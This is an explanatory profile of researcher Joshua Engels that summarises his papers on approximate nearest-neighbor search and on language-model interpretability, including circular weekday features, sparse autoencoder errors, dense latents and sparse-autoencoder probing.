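# Joshua Engels: From Vector Search to Interpretability at MIT and Google DeepMind

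## Education and early work on fast vector search

Joshua Engels is a machine learning researcher at Google DeepMind. His first papers were about searching huge collections of vectors quickly, and most of his papers since 2024 have been about what happens inside language models. He is a research scientist on the company's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety and Alignment team, according to *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, his profile page at MATS, a research program that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. Before that, he was a PhD student in Max Tegmark's group, working on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior by working out what its internal parts compute.

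*Practical Near Neighbor Search via Group Testing* (2021) lists Engels, Coleman and Anshumali Shrivastava, a Rice professor, at Rice University in Houston, with Engels in the computer science department. Engels's next known workplace was ThirdAI, a startup whose chief executive was Shrivastava. There, Engels and three colleagues wrote *DESSERT*, another search paper, which they first posted in October 2022. By the time they presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in late 2023, Engels had moved to MIT, and their slides listed him as "Previously at ThirdAI, now a PhD student at MIT". These dates come mostly from the author lines of papers.

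MIT's library holds Engels's 2025 thesis, *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, for a Master of Science in electrical engineering and computer science. Neither his papers nor MATS provides information on whether or when he received a degree from Rice, in which months he joined and left ThirdAI, when he moved to DeepMind, or whether he finished the PhD.

### Vectors, activations and features

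A vector is a list of numbers, and it can represent a text. An embedding model is a neural network trained to turn texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For example, "bicycle puncture repair" and "how to fix a flat tire" share no words, but their vectors should be close together.

Language models also compute vectors. At each layer, the model produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of the text. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations, such as "this word is a weekday". Single neurons are a poor guide to features because one neuron often responds in several unrelated contexts. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues describe a possible reason in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. A network may have more features than neurons, so each feature gets a direction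 in the space of activations instead of its own neuron.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to recover those directions. It learns a large dictionary of entries, called latents, and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. Each latent ideally stands for one concept, though Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, ask whether the method favors certain kinds of concept and misses others. A linear probe is simpler. The researcher picks a concept, collects activations from texts with and without it, and fits a weighted sum of the activation values that tells the two groups apart.

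### Why exact search is slow

Near-neighbor search finds the stored vectors most similar to a query vector. Web search, product recommendation and genome comparison depend on it. The obvious method compares the query with every stored vector. One collection in the 2021 paper has 97 million vectors of 4,096 numbers each, so a single query would take about 400 billion multiplications this way.

With two or three numbers per vector, a tree that divides up the space can rule out most of the collection without checking it. But the computing resources such exact methods need grow exponentially with the length of the vectors, and with hundreds of numbers per vector, a tree search checks nearly everything. Researchers therefore accept approximate answers and judge a method by its speed at a given recall, the share of the true nearest neighbors that it returns.

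### Group testing at Rice

Group testing goes back to 1943. A laboratory that expects few infections among many blood samples can mix the samples into pools and test each pool, since a negative result clears everyone in it. Engels and colleagues applied this method to vector search by treating the near neighbors of a query as the infected samples. Engels shared first authorship with Benjamin Coleman, who was then at Rice and later also worked at ThirdAI.

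Suppose a collection holds nine items, and item 5 is nearest to the query. A random split puts them into three groups, {1, 5, 8}, {2, 4, 9} and {3, 6, 7}. A test on each group checks whether it contains anything similar to the query, and only the first group tests positive. A second random split gives {2, 5, 6}, {1, 3, 9} and {4, 7, 8}, and again only the first group tests positive. Item 5 is the only member of both positive groups, so six tests identify it without checking any item individually. If both splits had put 5 and 8 together, a third would probably have separated them.

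This is hardly necessary for nine items, but it helps with larger sets. With N items in B groups, one round of tests cuts the candidates from N to N/B, and a second cuts them to about N/B². For a million items in a thousand groups, the two rounds take 2,000 tests and leave the true neighbor and, on average, about one other item.

This saves time only if testing a group is much faster than comparing the query with each member. The paper's tests use locality-sensitive hash functions, which turn vectors into whole numbers and give two vectors the same number with a probability equal to their similarity. For each group, the program keeps one row of bits per hash function and switches on the bits that correspond to the members' hash values. To test the group, it hashes the query with the same functions and counts how many of the corresponding bits are on. If enough are on, the group tests positive.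 The program never computes a distance and does not need to keep the original vectors.

The tests sometimes err. A false alarm matters little, since the next shuffle will usually remove it, but a miss in any one round loses the neighbor for good. How often this happens depends on how clearly the neighbors stand out. The authors proved that search time grows roughly as N to the power ½ + γ, leaving out logarithmic factors, where γ is small if there is a wide gap in similarity between the least similar true neighbor and the most similar non-neighbor. To beat a full scan, γ must be below ½. By their definition of γ, this means the most similar non-neighbor must score lower than the cube of the least similar neighbor's score. If that neighbor scores 0.9, every non-neighbor must score below about 0.73.

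That is a demanding condition, so Engels and his coauthors recommend the method for problems where the neighbors are very similar to the query and advise against it where weak matches matter. They reported speedups of 2 to 10 times on many tasks, including a fourfold speedup over HNSW, a leading method that searches by walking a graph, on raw DNA sequencer data at 80% recall. The difference in the time taken to build an index was even larger. For the 97 million vectors, their program built its index in 40 seconds using 3.5 gigabytes of memory. Facebook's FAISS library took 12 hours to build an index of similar size, and HNSW needed more than five days and over a terabyte of memory.

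### Searching with sets of vectors at ThirdAI

ThirdAI wanted to make it possible to train and run large neural networks on ordinary processors, without the specialized chips that most AI companies rely on, as its staff explain in Lakshman, Pranav and colleagues (2023), *How ThirdAI uses Ray for Parallel Training of Billion-Parameter Neural Networks*. Engels and eleven co-authors described the company's system for training search and recommendation models on such processors in Meisburger, Lakshman and colleagues (2023), *BOLT*. His main paper from this period is Engels, Coleman and colleagues, *DESSERT*, which addresses a harder form of the search problem.

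One vector is a crude summary of a long document. The search model ColBERT instead represents each document and query as a set of vectors, about one per word. To score a document, it finds the best match in the document for each query word and adds up those matches. For a two-word query, a document whose best matches are 0.9 and 0.8 scores 1.7. It beats a document that contains the first word exactly (1.0) but has nothing close to the second (0.2), which scores 1.2.

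An ordinary index of single vectors handles this badly. It would rank the second document first because of one perfect match. It would also be enormous, with a billion vectors for a million documents of a thousand words each. When Engels and his coauthors tested a leading single-vector method, it found the right passage among its first 1,000 results 77% of the time, while their own method did so at least 95% of the time.

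DESSERT replaces each word's vector with a list of hash values. Two vectors receive the same hash value with a probability equal to their similarity, so the share of hash functions on which they agree estimates that similarity. If 48 of 64 functions agree, the estimate is 0.75. Typical word vectors are so alike that a single hash function would give about a third of a document's words the same hash value, so the program chains several functions. With C functions in a chain, the agreement rate estimates the similarity to the power C, and the program takes the C-th root to recover the similarity. It then uses these estimates to find the best match for each query word and combines the matches' estimated similarities into a score.

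Memory was the main engineering obstacle, since every document needs its own hash table. For a million documents, standard tables would have used 196 gigabytes even when empty. Engels and his coauthors designed a compact version that stores a million documents of a hundred vectors each in 14.7 gigabytes.

They compared DESSERT with PLAID, an already optimized version of ColBERT's search, on MS MARCO, a benchmark of 8.8 million passages. The accuracy score in the top-10 rows is mean reciprocal rank, which gives full credit for a right answer in first place, half for second place, and so on.

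| Task and method | Time per query | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10, DESSERT (fast) | 9.5 ms | 35.7 |
| Top 10, DESSERT (slower) | 15.5 ms | 37.2 |
| Top 10, PLAID | 45.1 ms | 39.2 |
| Top 1,000, DESSERT (fast) | 22.7 ms | 95.1% recall |
| Top 1,000, DESSERT (slower) | 32.3 ms | 96.0% recall |
| Top 1,000, PLAID | 100 ms | 97.5% recall |

The speedup is between about 3 and 5 times. The authors call the loss in accuracy minimal, which is fair for the longer lists. At the fastest top-10 setting, the score drops by about 9%, and whether that is minimal depends on the use. Online shops, the paper's own example, often cannot wait more than 20 to 30 milliseconds, so they may prefer a slightly worse result that arrives in time. On a second group of benchmarks, the authors found gains of 2 to 5 times on six of ten datasets.

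The method's guarantee assumes that the program scores every document, but in practice a rough filter first narrows the collection to a few thousand. One problem Engels and colleagues listed for future work was finding a search method whose running time grows more slowly than the collection.

### Searching within a range at MIT

People often want the nearest match that also meets a condition, such as hiking photos from last summer or a similar jacket for under $100. Engels, Landrum and colleagues (2024) called this window search in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search with Window Filters*. Engels was by then in MIT's computer science laboratory, and his coauthors included Julian Shun from the same laboratory and Laxman Dhulipala at the University of Maryland.

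There are two easy ways to do this. One is to compare the query with every item in the date range, which is fine for a day's photos but slow for a year's. The other is to search the whole collection and discard results outside the range, fetching more until one falls inside it. This works when the range covers most of the collection, but wastes nearly all the computation when the range covers only a small part.

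Engels and his coauthors handle the middle ground with a tree of search indexes. They sort the items by date and build an ordinary approximate index on all of them, then split the list in half, build an index on each half, and keep splitting. With eight photos numbered by date, a query for photos 3 to 8 needs only the indexes on 3–4 and 5–8, and the program returns the better of the two results. Any range can be divided into such blocks, and the number of blocks grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size.

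They also tried searching only the smallest block that contains the whole range and discarding results outside the range. This fails for a narrow range that straddles the midpoint, because the only block containing it is the entire collection. Adding overlapping blocks fixes this. In the version they tested, every range fit inside a block at most four times as wide.

The table below shows how many times faster the best of these methods was than the better of the two easy ways, at 95% recall. The columns give the share of the collection that falls inside the range, and a figure below 1 means the new methods were slower.

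| Dataset | 1/2048 | 1/128 | 1/64 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep (image vectors) | 10.5 | 77.6 | 24.3 | 9.4 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| SIFT (image vectors) | 1.4 | 8.7 | 16.5 | 11.3 | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| GloVe (word vectors) | 1.9 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.92 |
| Redcaps (dated photos) | 2.3 | 10.1 | 17.2 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 0.90 |

The 75-fold speedup comes from one dataset, at one range width, with randomly assigned labels. On Redcaps, a set of 11.6 million online images with real timestamps that is closer to actual use, the best speedup was 17-fold. The tree also needs more space and takes longer to build. On Deep, it needed 53 gigabytes and two hours, compared with 7 gigabytes and 17 minutes for a single index. When most queries cover half the collection or more, searching a single index and discarding the results outside the range is still the better choice.

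Engels kept publishing on search as most of his work turned to interpretability. The online bibliography *Joshua Engels* lists twelve papers from 2025, including one on search and another on clustering that relies on search. He is third author of the search paper, *CleANN* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which deals with collections that change constantly. Many fast indexes are graphs in which each item links to some of its neighbors, and a search follows these links toward the query. Deleting items leaves dead ends. An earlier system repaired these in periodic sweeps of the whole graph, during which its speed could fall more than tenfold. CleANN repairs dead ends as searches encounter them, and adds links between regions that the order of insertion has left poorly connected.

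The 2025 version reported searches 7 to 1,200 times as fast as that earlier system's. The final version, Zhang, Wei and colleagues' *CleanANN*, appeared in July 2026 and still lists an MIT address for Engels. It compares the system with newer rivals. The system handled 12 to 18 times as many operations as the research system Wolverine++, but only 1.14 to 1.26 times as many as IP-DiskANN, which the researchers regard as the best in industry.

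## Joining Max Tegmark's group and finding circular features

Engels and colleagues posted their window search paper on February 1, 2024. Less than four months later, Engels was first author of a paper on how language models represent the days of the week. He wrote it in the research group of Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who also advised his 2025 thesis. His papers and his MATS profile do not give the date he joined the group or his reason for changing subjects.

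Engels and Isaac Liao shared first authorship of the original version, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), and their co-authors were Eric Michaud, Wes Gurnee and Tegmark. Michaud was a physics PhD student at MIT who had studied mathematics at Berkeley. He had co-written a 2022 paper with Tegmark on small networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The networks that learned the general rule had arranged the numbers in a circle. Liao had worked with Michaud and Tegmark on turning trained networks into readable programs. Gurnee and Tegmark had reported in 2023 that language models represent latitude, longitude and dates along straight lines. Such findings had helped inspire the view that Engels and his co-authors now questioned.

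### One direction per concept

That view, the linear representation hypothesis, holds that a model represents each concept along a single direction in the space of activations, and that each activation is a sum of a few such directions. Its best-known support comes from early word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen".

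Engels and his coauthors accepted that a language model's activations are sums of features, but disputed that every feature is a single direction. They proposed that some features have two or more dimensions. For instance, a model could represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which requires two dimensions.

Any two directions span a plane, so the authors needed a rule for when two dimensions belong to one feature. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible.

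The authors give latitude and longitude as an example of independent parts. A model needs both to place a city, but the authors treat the two numbers as independent, which makes them two features that often appear together. For parts that never occur together, they give the example of a word's language, with one axis for English, another for French and so on. A word lies on only one axis at a time. Dog breeds would work the same way if the model gave each breed its own axis.

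Days on a circle can't be split in either way. The two coordinates aren't independent, because knowing one always narrows down the other, however one turns the axes. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a point with a horizontal position of 1 must have a vertical position of 0, and a point with a horizontal position of 0 must have a vertical position of 1 or −1. The coordinates also aren't mutually exclusive, because most days need a nonzero value on both axes.

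Activations are noisy, so the authors replaced the yes-or-no definition with two scores. The separability index measures how much can be learned about one part of the feature from the other, using the rotation that makes this amount smallest. A low score means the feature splits easily. For a flat shape, the mixture index is the largest share of points that fall in a thin band around any one straight line. A high score suggests that much of the shape is really a line.

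Features with more dimensions take up more of a model's activation space, which leaves room for fewer features. In a model with d numbers per activation, the number of directions that can be nearly perpendicular to each other grows roughly as e^(Cδ²d), where δ is the overlap allowed and C is a constant. For features with up to k dimensions, Engels and his coauthors could guarantee only about (1/k)e^(Cδ²d/k²). For planes, where k = 2, the exponent is about a quarter as large. The team concluded that models would use extra dimensions only for concepts that need them. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which every feature has the maximum number of dimensions.

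### Searching for shapes

The search started from sparse autoencoders. Each latent, or dictionary entry, contributes one direction, so an autoencoder needs several latents to rebuild a circle. If many latents lie in the same plane, some will point in similar directions. Engels and his coauthors therefore grouped latents by the similarity of their directions. For each group, they rebuilt the model's activations using only that group's latents, which removed everything else in the activations, and plotted the result.

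They applied this to GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and Mistral 7B, a larger model from the French company Mistral. In GPT-2, they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months. The direction of greatest variation in these groups reflected how strongly the feature was active, and the circle usually appeared in the next two directions. They suggest that the whole shape is better thought of as a cone.

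The researchers picked out these circles by eye. Michaud wrote in an online comment that they made 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents and inspected plots of 500. He listed only twelve as possibly interesting, including an axis from Republican to Democrat and one that ordered numbers by value. Of about 2,000 groups from Mistral 7B, he found only the days and months clearly interesting. The researchers had also tried grouping latents by how often they were active together, but found nothing comparable.

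As a check, Engels and his co-authors then ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 groups by a combination of the two scores. Weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. This is good evidence that the circles are unusual, but the exact ranks depend on how the scores are combined. Under another formula they tried, weekdays came 8th, years 12th and months 105th.

### Two days from Monday

A circle is convenient for calendar arithmetic. If the seven days are evenly spaced around it, moving forward one day is a turn of 360/7, or about 51 degrees. Moving forward two days from Monday is a turn of about 103 degrees, which ends at Wednesday. Moving forward four days from Friday passes Sunday and ends at Tuesday, with no special rule for the start of a new week.

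To find out whether models use their circles this way, Engels and his coauthors asked them about every combination of a starting day and a delay of one to seven days, and did the same for months, with delays of up to twelve months. They also tested Meta's Llama 3 8B. They took the day or month to which each model gave the highest probability as its answer.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
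|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing, on average | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the arithmetic, so finding a shape in a model doesn't prove that the model computes with it. The larger models also failed when given the same sums as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

The more informative experiments changed the activations directly. The researchers fitted a linear probe to predict a day's position on the circle from the activation at the day's name. In a prompt about two days from Monday, they could then replace Monday's position with Friday's. If the model gets the starting day from the circle, its answer should change from Wednesday to Sunday. They also set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts, because it might still encode the original day.

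In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a real Friday prompt. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the end of the prompt. The researchers also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, and the answer depended on the angle. These tests show that the circle is enough to set the day the model starts from, but the model may also record the day elsewhere, and it may not reach the answer by turning the point around the circle.

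At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the authors repeated the replacement using the plane that the autoencoder had found. On average, the model then scored the new answer 2.01 points above the old one, compared with 2.58 points for the plane fitted directly to the weekday prompts. When they reused both planes at layer 6, the fitted plane left the two answers almost tied, while the autoencoder's plane gave the new answer a lead of 2.32 points. They took this as a hint that the autoencoder's plane was closer to the model's own feature.

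### The dispute over "linear"

Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah responded to the paper in the company's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*. He wrote that his team's earlier definition of the linear representation hypothesis had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the separate claim that they are linear in the mathematical sense. Mathematical linearity requires that features combine by addition and that a stronger instance of a feature is a scaled-up version of a weaker one. A circular feature can meet both requirements, because scaling the point for Monday moves it along a ray from the center, and the model can add the circular feature to its other features.

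Under this definition, the weekday circle is a linear feature with two dimensions. Olah considered mathematical linearity much more important than whether features are one-dimensional. Researchers can keep most of their methods with small changes if some features have several dimensions, but they have to rethink basic questions, such as how to interpret a model's weights, if features do not add together.

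Engels and his coauthors agreed that "linear" was too broad a word for what they disputed, and changed the title. The final version, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025), was a poster at the machine learning conference ICLR. They conceded little, because they had always described activations as sums.

Olah raised the harder question of what makes a circle one feature rather than seven separate directions in the same plane. He suggested checking whether a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would favor a single continuous feature. The final paper contains a test of this kind. In ordinary text, Engels and his coauthors had found the days clustered at seven corners with nothing between them. But when they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the early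 phrase moved toward Sunday and the late one toward Tuesday.

The authors called their evidence for multi-dimensional features preliminary and did not know why they had found so few interpretable ones. There might be few to find, most might have more than two dimensions, or the search might be too weak. They also noted that their definition of irreducible is purely statistical, so calling a shape irreducible does not show that the model uses it.

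In his thesis, *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels described the same work as the "first definitive evidence of causal, multi-dimensional features" and said it refuted the one-dimensional hypothesis. Finding only a few circles is enough for that, because a single counterexample refutes a claim about all features. But the refutation depends on the circle being one feature, and newer experiments have made that less certain.

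### Later tests of the circle

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) re-examined the space between the days on the circle, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps and measured how the model's output changed. The output changed little near each day and rapidly between days, as one would expect if the days were seven separate states.

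They also reproduced the time-of-day shift and found it small. Adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. They then had the model predict an hour, with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Pushing Wednesday halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute. An equal push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours, so the model evidently represents the time of day outside the circle.

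The gaps also did not represent doubt about which day it was. When a prompt was less certain about the day, the activation mostly moved toward the center and stayed in line with one of the candidates. Gupta and colleagues, who thank Engels for comments on a draft, argue only that positions between the days have no meaning for the model, not that the circular arrangement is an accident. Weekdays are a hard case for continuity because there are only seven of them, and the researchers left concepts such as color for future work.

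Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that the same Llama model does calendar arithmetic by ordinary addition rather than by rotating around the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. They checked this by moving activations between prompts. When they inserted the internal result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Inserting the result from the August question into an ordinary sum made the model complete it with 14, or sometimes 114.

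Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that part of the layer. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. The model still represents the starting month on a circle, but a circle for the answer appears only in later layers, after the model has done the sum.

These findings are compatible with the 2024 interventions, which changed the starting day and left the rest of the computation to the model. But they undercut the original abstract's claim that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and caution that others may work differently.

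Gurnee, who had since moved to Anthropic, helped find a case in which a model does compute by rotating a curve. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict when the next word will not fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) showed how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve that winds through six dimensions, and the line width on a similar curve. Some of its attention heads, which relate one position in the text to another, rotate one curve relative to the other so that the two match when the end of the line is a certain distance away. When the researchers replaced the six-dimensional position for one character count with that for another, the model broke the line in a different place.

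Newer evidence also suggests why the 2024 search found so few shapes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) chose concepts such as age, temperature and color in advance and found curved arrangements for them in Llama 3.1 8B. Autoencoders tended to break these curves into fragments, with some latents covering a short stretch and others overlapping. The latents for one curve need not point in similar directions, so the researchers concluded that grouping by direction, as Engels and his coauthors had done, can miss the curve. Looking for latents that tend to be active together or to exclude each other worked better.

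In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) changed the autoencoder itself. Each latent responds to products of pairs of activation values, so it can pick out a curved region such as an ellipsoid. They reported that multi-dimensional shapes are "highly prevalent" in language models. Michaud had formed the opposite impression after looking at thousands of plots, though he had warned that the method, the autoencoders or the models might be the reason.

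## Testing the limits of sparse autoencoders and of oversight

Engels and his co-authors found their circles in the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder can rebuild. An autoencoder's copy of an activation is never exact, and subtracting the copy from the original leaves an error vector. Engels's next project, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), was about these errors. The three researchers called whatever the autoencoder leaves unexplained "dark matter." The second author, Logan Riggs Smith, was an independent researcher.

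### What autoencoders miss

Adding latents to an autoencoder can reduce its error, but Leo Gao and colleagues had found that the error levels off above zero as autoencoders grow. Engels and his co-authors wanted to know what the remaining error contained.

Engels and his coauthors took public autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For each autoencoder, they fitted a linear formula that predicts its error from the activation it is given. About half of the error vector was predictable, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the autoencoder, so the errors were not entirely random. The size of the error was easier to predict, with a predictable share of over 90% according to the abstract and 70% to 95% in the full results.

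These autoencoders' copies of activations are often too short, by about 10% for the Gemma models, so the formula might have scored well just by correcting their length. If so, its predictions would have pointed in the same direction as the activation, but they were about 60 degrees off. Engels and his coauthors concluded that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large regions of activation space. Larger autoencoders also tended to make large errors on the same words as smaller ones.

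Engels and colleagues split the error into a linear part, which their formula could predict, and a nonlinear remainder. In the middle layers, with the number of active latents held fixed, adding latents to the dictionary shrank only the linear part, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same size. Suppose a small autoencoder leaves 30% of the variation in activations unexplained, half of it linear and half nonlinear. A much larger one that removes two thirds of the linear part still leaves 20% unexplained, and no amount of further growth gets below 15%. In some other layers the nonlinear part fell a little, and the forecast for autoencoders larger than any they tested is an extrapolation.

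To check that the two parts differ, the researchers trained a new autoencoder on each. The one trained on the linear part left 54% of it unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are small but fit the idea that the linear part contains more features that the original autoencoder has yet to learn. Each part harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part is not harmless noise. A better procedure for choosing which latents to activate cut the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The researchers recommended making autoencoders "better, not just bigger".

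### Two improvements and some busy latents

Engels also worked on two ways of improving autoencoders. One, described in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024), reduced the computation needed to train large ones. It divided the dictionary among several small autoencoders and added a router that sends each activation to just one of them. Eight small autoencoders with 24,576 latents each provide 196,608 latents but need only about as much computation as one. On GPT-2, this design often used about a tenth of the computation of a standard autoencoder to reach the same accuracy. It was less accurate than a standard autoencoder with the same total number of latents, partly because the small autoencoders learned some of the same features. Between 5% and 10% of the latents were near-copies of others.

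The second improvement changed the language model instead of the autoencoder. When researchers replace a model's activation with the autoencoder's copy, the model gets worse at predicting the next word. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) kept the model's original weights fixed and trained small corrections to them, so that its predictions with the copy inserted came closer to its normal ones. This removed 30% to 55% of the added prediction loss. The method also helped when they inserted several autoencoders at once, which otherwise severely worsens a model's predictions. With seven in Llama 3.1 8B, the loss fell from 7.83 to 2.78. However, researchers who use this method are explaining a slightly different model from the original.

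A latent that stands for one concept should be active on few words, but some are active on 10% to 50% of them, and researchers suspected that these dense latents were accidents of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, with Engels as third author, tested this in a later paper, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). They deleted the directions of the dense latents from a model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead deleted the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder learned dense latents again, so these latents must reflect something in the model itself.

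Some of these latents tracked the distance from the start of a sentence, information a model always needs. Others raised or lowered the probability of words with a certain first letter. For one of them, 98 of the 100 word pieces it affected most began with R. A third group helped control how confident the model's predictions were. But some others seemed to have meanings that changed with the text, rather than fixed ones that a researcher could look up. One pair distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one passage, and health care from press conferences in another.

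### The sparse probing project

All this work measured autoencoders by how well they describe activations. Engels next asked whether the descriptions are useful. Nobody can check an autoencoder's dictionary directly, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) proposed an indirect check in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* If latents capture a model's real concepts, they should help with some practical task, and the team chose training probes.

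Engels and Subhash Kantamneni led the project jointly. Kantamneni was a master's student at MIT whom Tegmark also advised, according to SCAI's *Subhash Kantamneni* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government website. They did the work at MATS under Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, according to his MATS profile, *Neel Nanda*. The paper's acknowledgments confirm the MATS connection, and its contribution statement lists Nanda as the primary senior author. MATS lists Engels as its fellow on the paper.

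The project began as a two-week sprint that Nanda had proposed, with Senthooran Rajamanoharan as teaching assistant. It probably took place in late 2024, because the first write-up calls an October 2024 update from Anthropic recent, and the full paper followed in February 2025. That write-up was a post titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" and signed Subhash and Josh. On more than 60 datasets, probes built on latents beat ordinary ones 27% of the time, rising to 35% when there were fewer than 34 training examples. When many of the training labels were wrong, they won on over 60% of datasets. The post concluded that these probes were a useful addition to a researcher's toolkit, but the full paper reversed that conclusion.

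For the paper, they collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions. Did this headline run on the front page? Does the second half of a text follow from the first? Is this athlete a basketball player? They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the activation at the last word. To build an autoencoder probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and fitted a weighted sum of them. They compared it with five standard methods applied to the raw activations:

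- logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum
- the same kind of regression after compressing the activations
- a vote among the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees
- a small neural network

They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Anyone who tests ten equally good probes and reports only the best score will seem to have made progress, because test scores vary by chance. Engels devised a safeguard that the authors call the "quiver of arrows". It imitates a researcher who picks whichever method does best on a separate set of validation examples, and only then measures it on the test set. The authors did this once with the five standard methods and once with autoencoder probes added, and compared the test scores.

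With plenty of clean data, adding autoencoder probes made the results slightly worse. The researchers had partly expected this, since an autoencoder discards some of the information in an activation. They hoped that a small set of meaningful latents would make up for this loss in harder conditions, where an ordinary probe might learn the wrong pattern.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of using autoencoder probes |
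|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | "Yes" examples from 5% to 95% of the data | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted data | Test texts translated or otherwise altered, for 8 datasets | Often worse |

The last two rows compare one autoencoder probe with logistic regression, because validation examples are a poor guide when their labels are wrong or when the test data differ from them. In one case of shifted data, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English texts almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 on French translations. The latent was active on the English phrase but not on the French one, so it represented something narrower than the idea of a living room.

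### How the early advantage disappeared

Kantamneni and Engels had wanted autoencoders to outperform conventional methods. But in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they described how, throughout the project, they repeatedly found a promising result for autoencoders, looked harder for a good conventional method, and saw the gain disappear.

The first case was label noise. Autoencoder probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets when the authors picked the best probe by its test score. Once they picked it using validation data instead, they could no longer reliably tell which method would do better, so the earlier wins were probably luck.

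Autoencoder probes also seemed to have an advantage when they used more than the last word of a text. Anthropic had reported a slight gain, on only one dataset, for autoencoder probes that took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, their autoencoder probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the conventional probes still used only the last word. After the researchers gave the conventional probes a way to learn which words to focus on, the autoencoder probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. Anthropic had also let its conventional probe use the whole text, but by taking the highest value of each number in the activation, which works poorly because a single number in an activation usually has no meaning of its own.

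The authors were most excited about finding faults in datasets. In one dataset, the task is to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text, and a single latent scored 0.82 on it. The latent responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts tended to end with a period and the human ones with a space, so a probe could do well without learning anything about writing style. An ordinary probe could also reveal this fault, although at first it seemed that only an autoencoder could. Nanda suggested running an ordinary probe over a large collection of other texts to see what it responded to, and it responded to punctuation too.

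Something similar happened with CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or not. One latent's predictions repeatedly conflicted with the labels, and often the predictions seemed to be right. For instance, "This hat I believe that he was wearing" was labeled grammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. Logistic regression also picked out many of the suspect sentences, but here the latent kept some of its advantage, classifying the mislabeled sentences considerably more accurately.

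Across eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, the later ones made slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. Designers had mostly been competing on how accurately their autoencoders rebuild activations, and Kantamneni and Engels took the lack of a clear improvement as a sign that such accuracy is a poor guide to usefulness.

### Discovery or classification

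The main defense of autoencoders is that probing is the wrong way to test them. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder doesn't require anyone to choose a concept in advance, so its natural use is to find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

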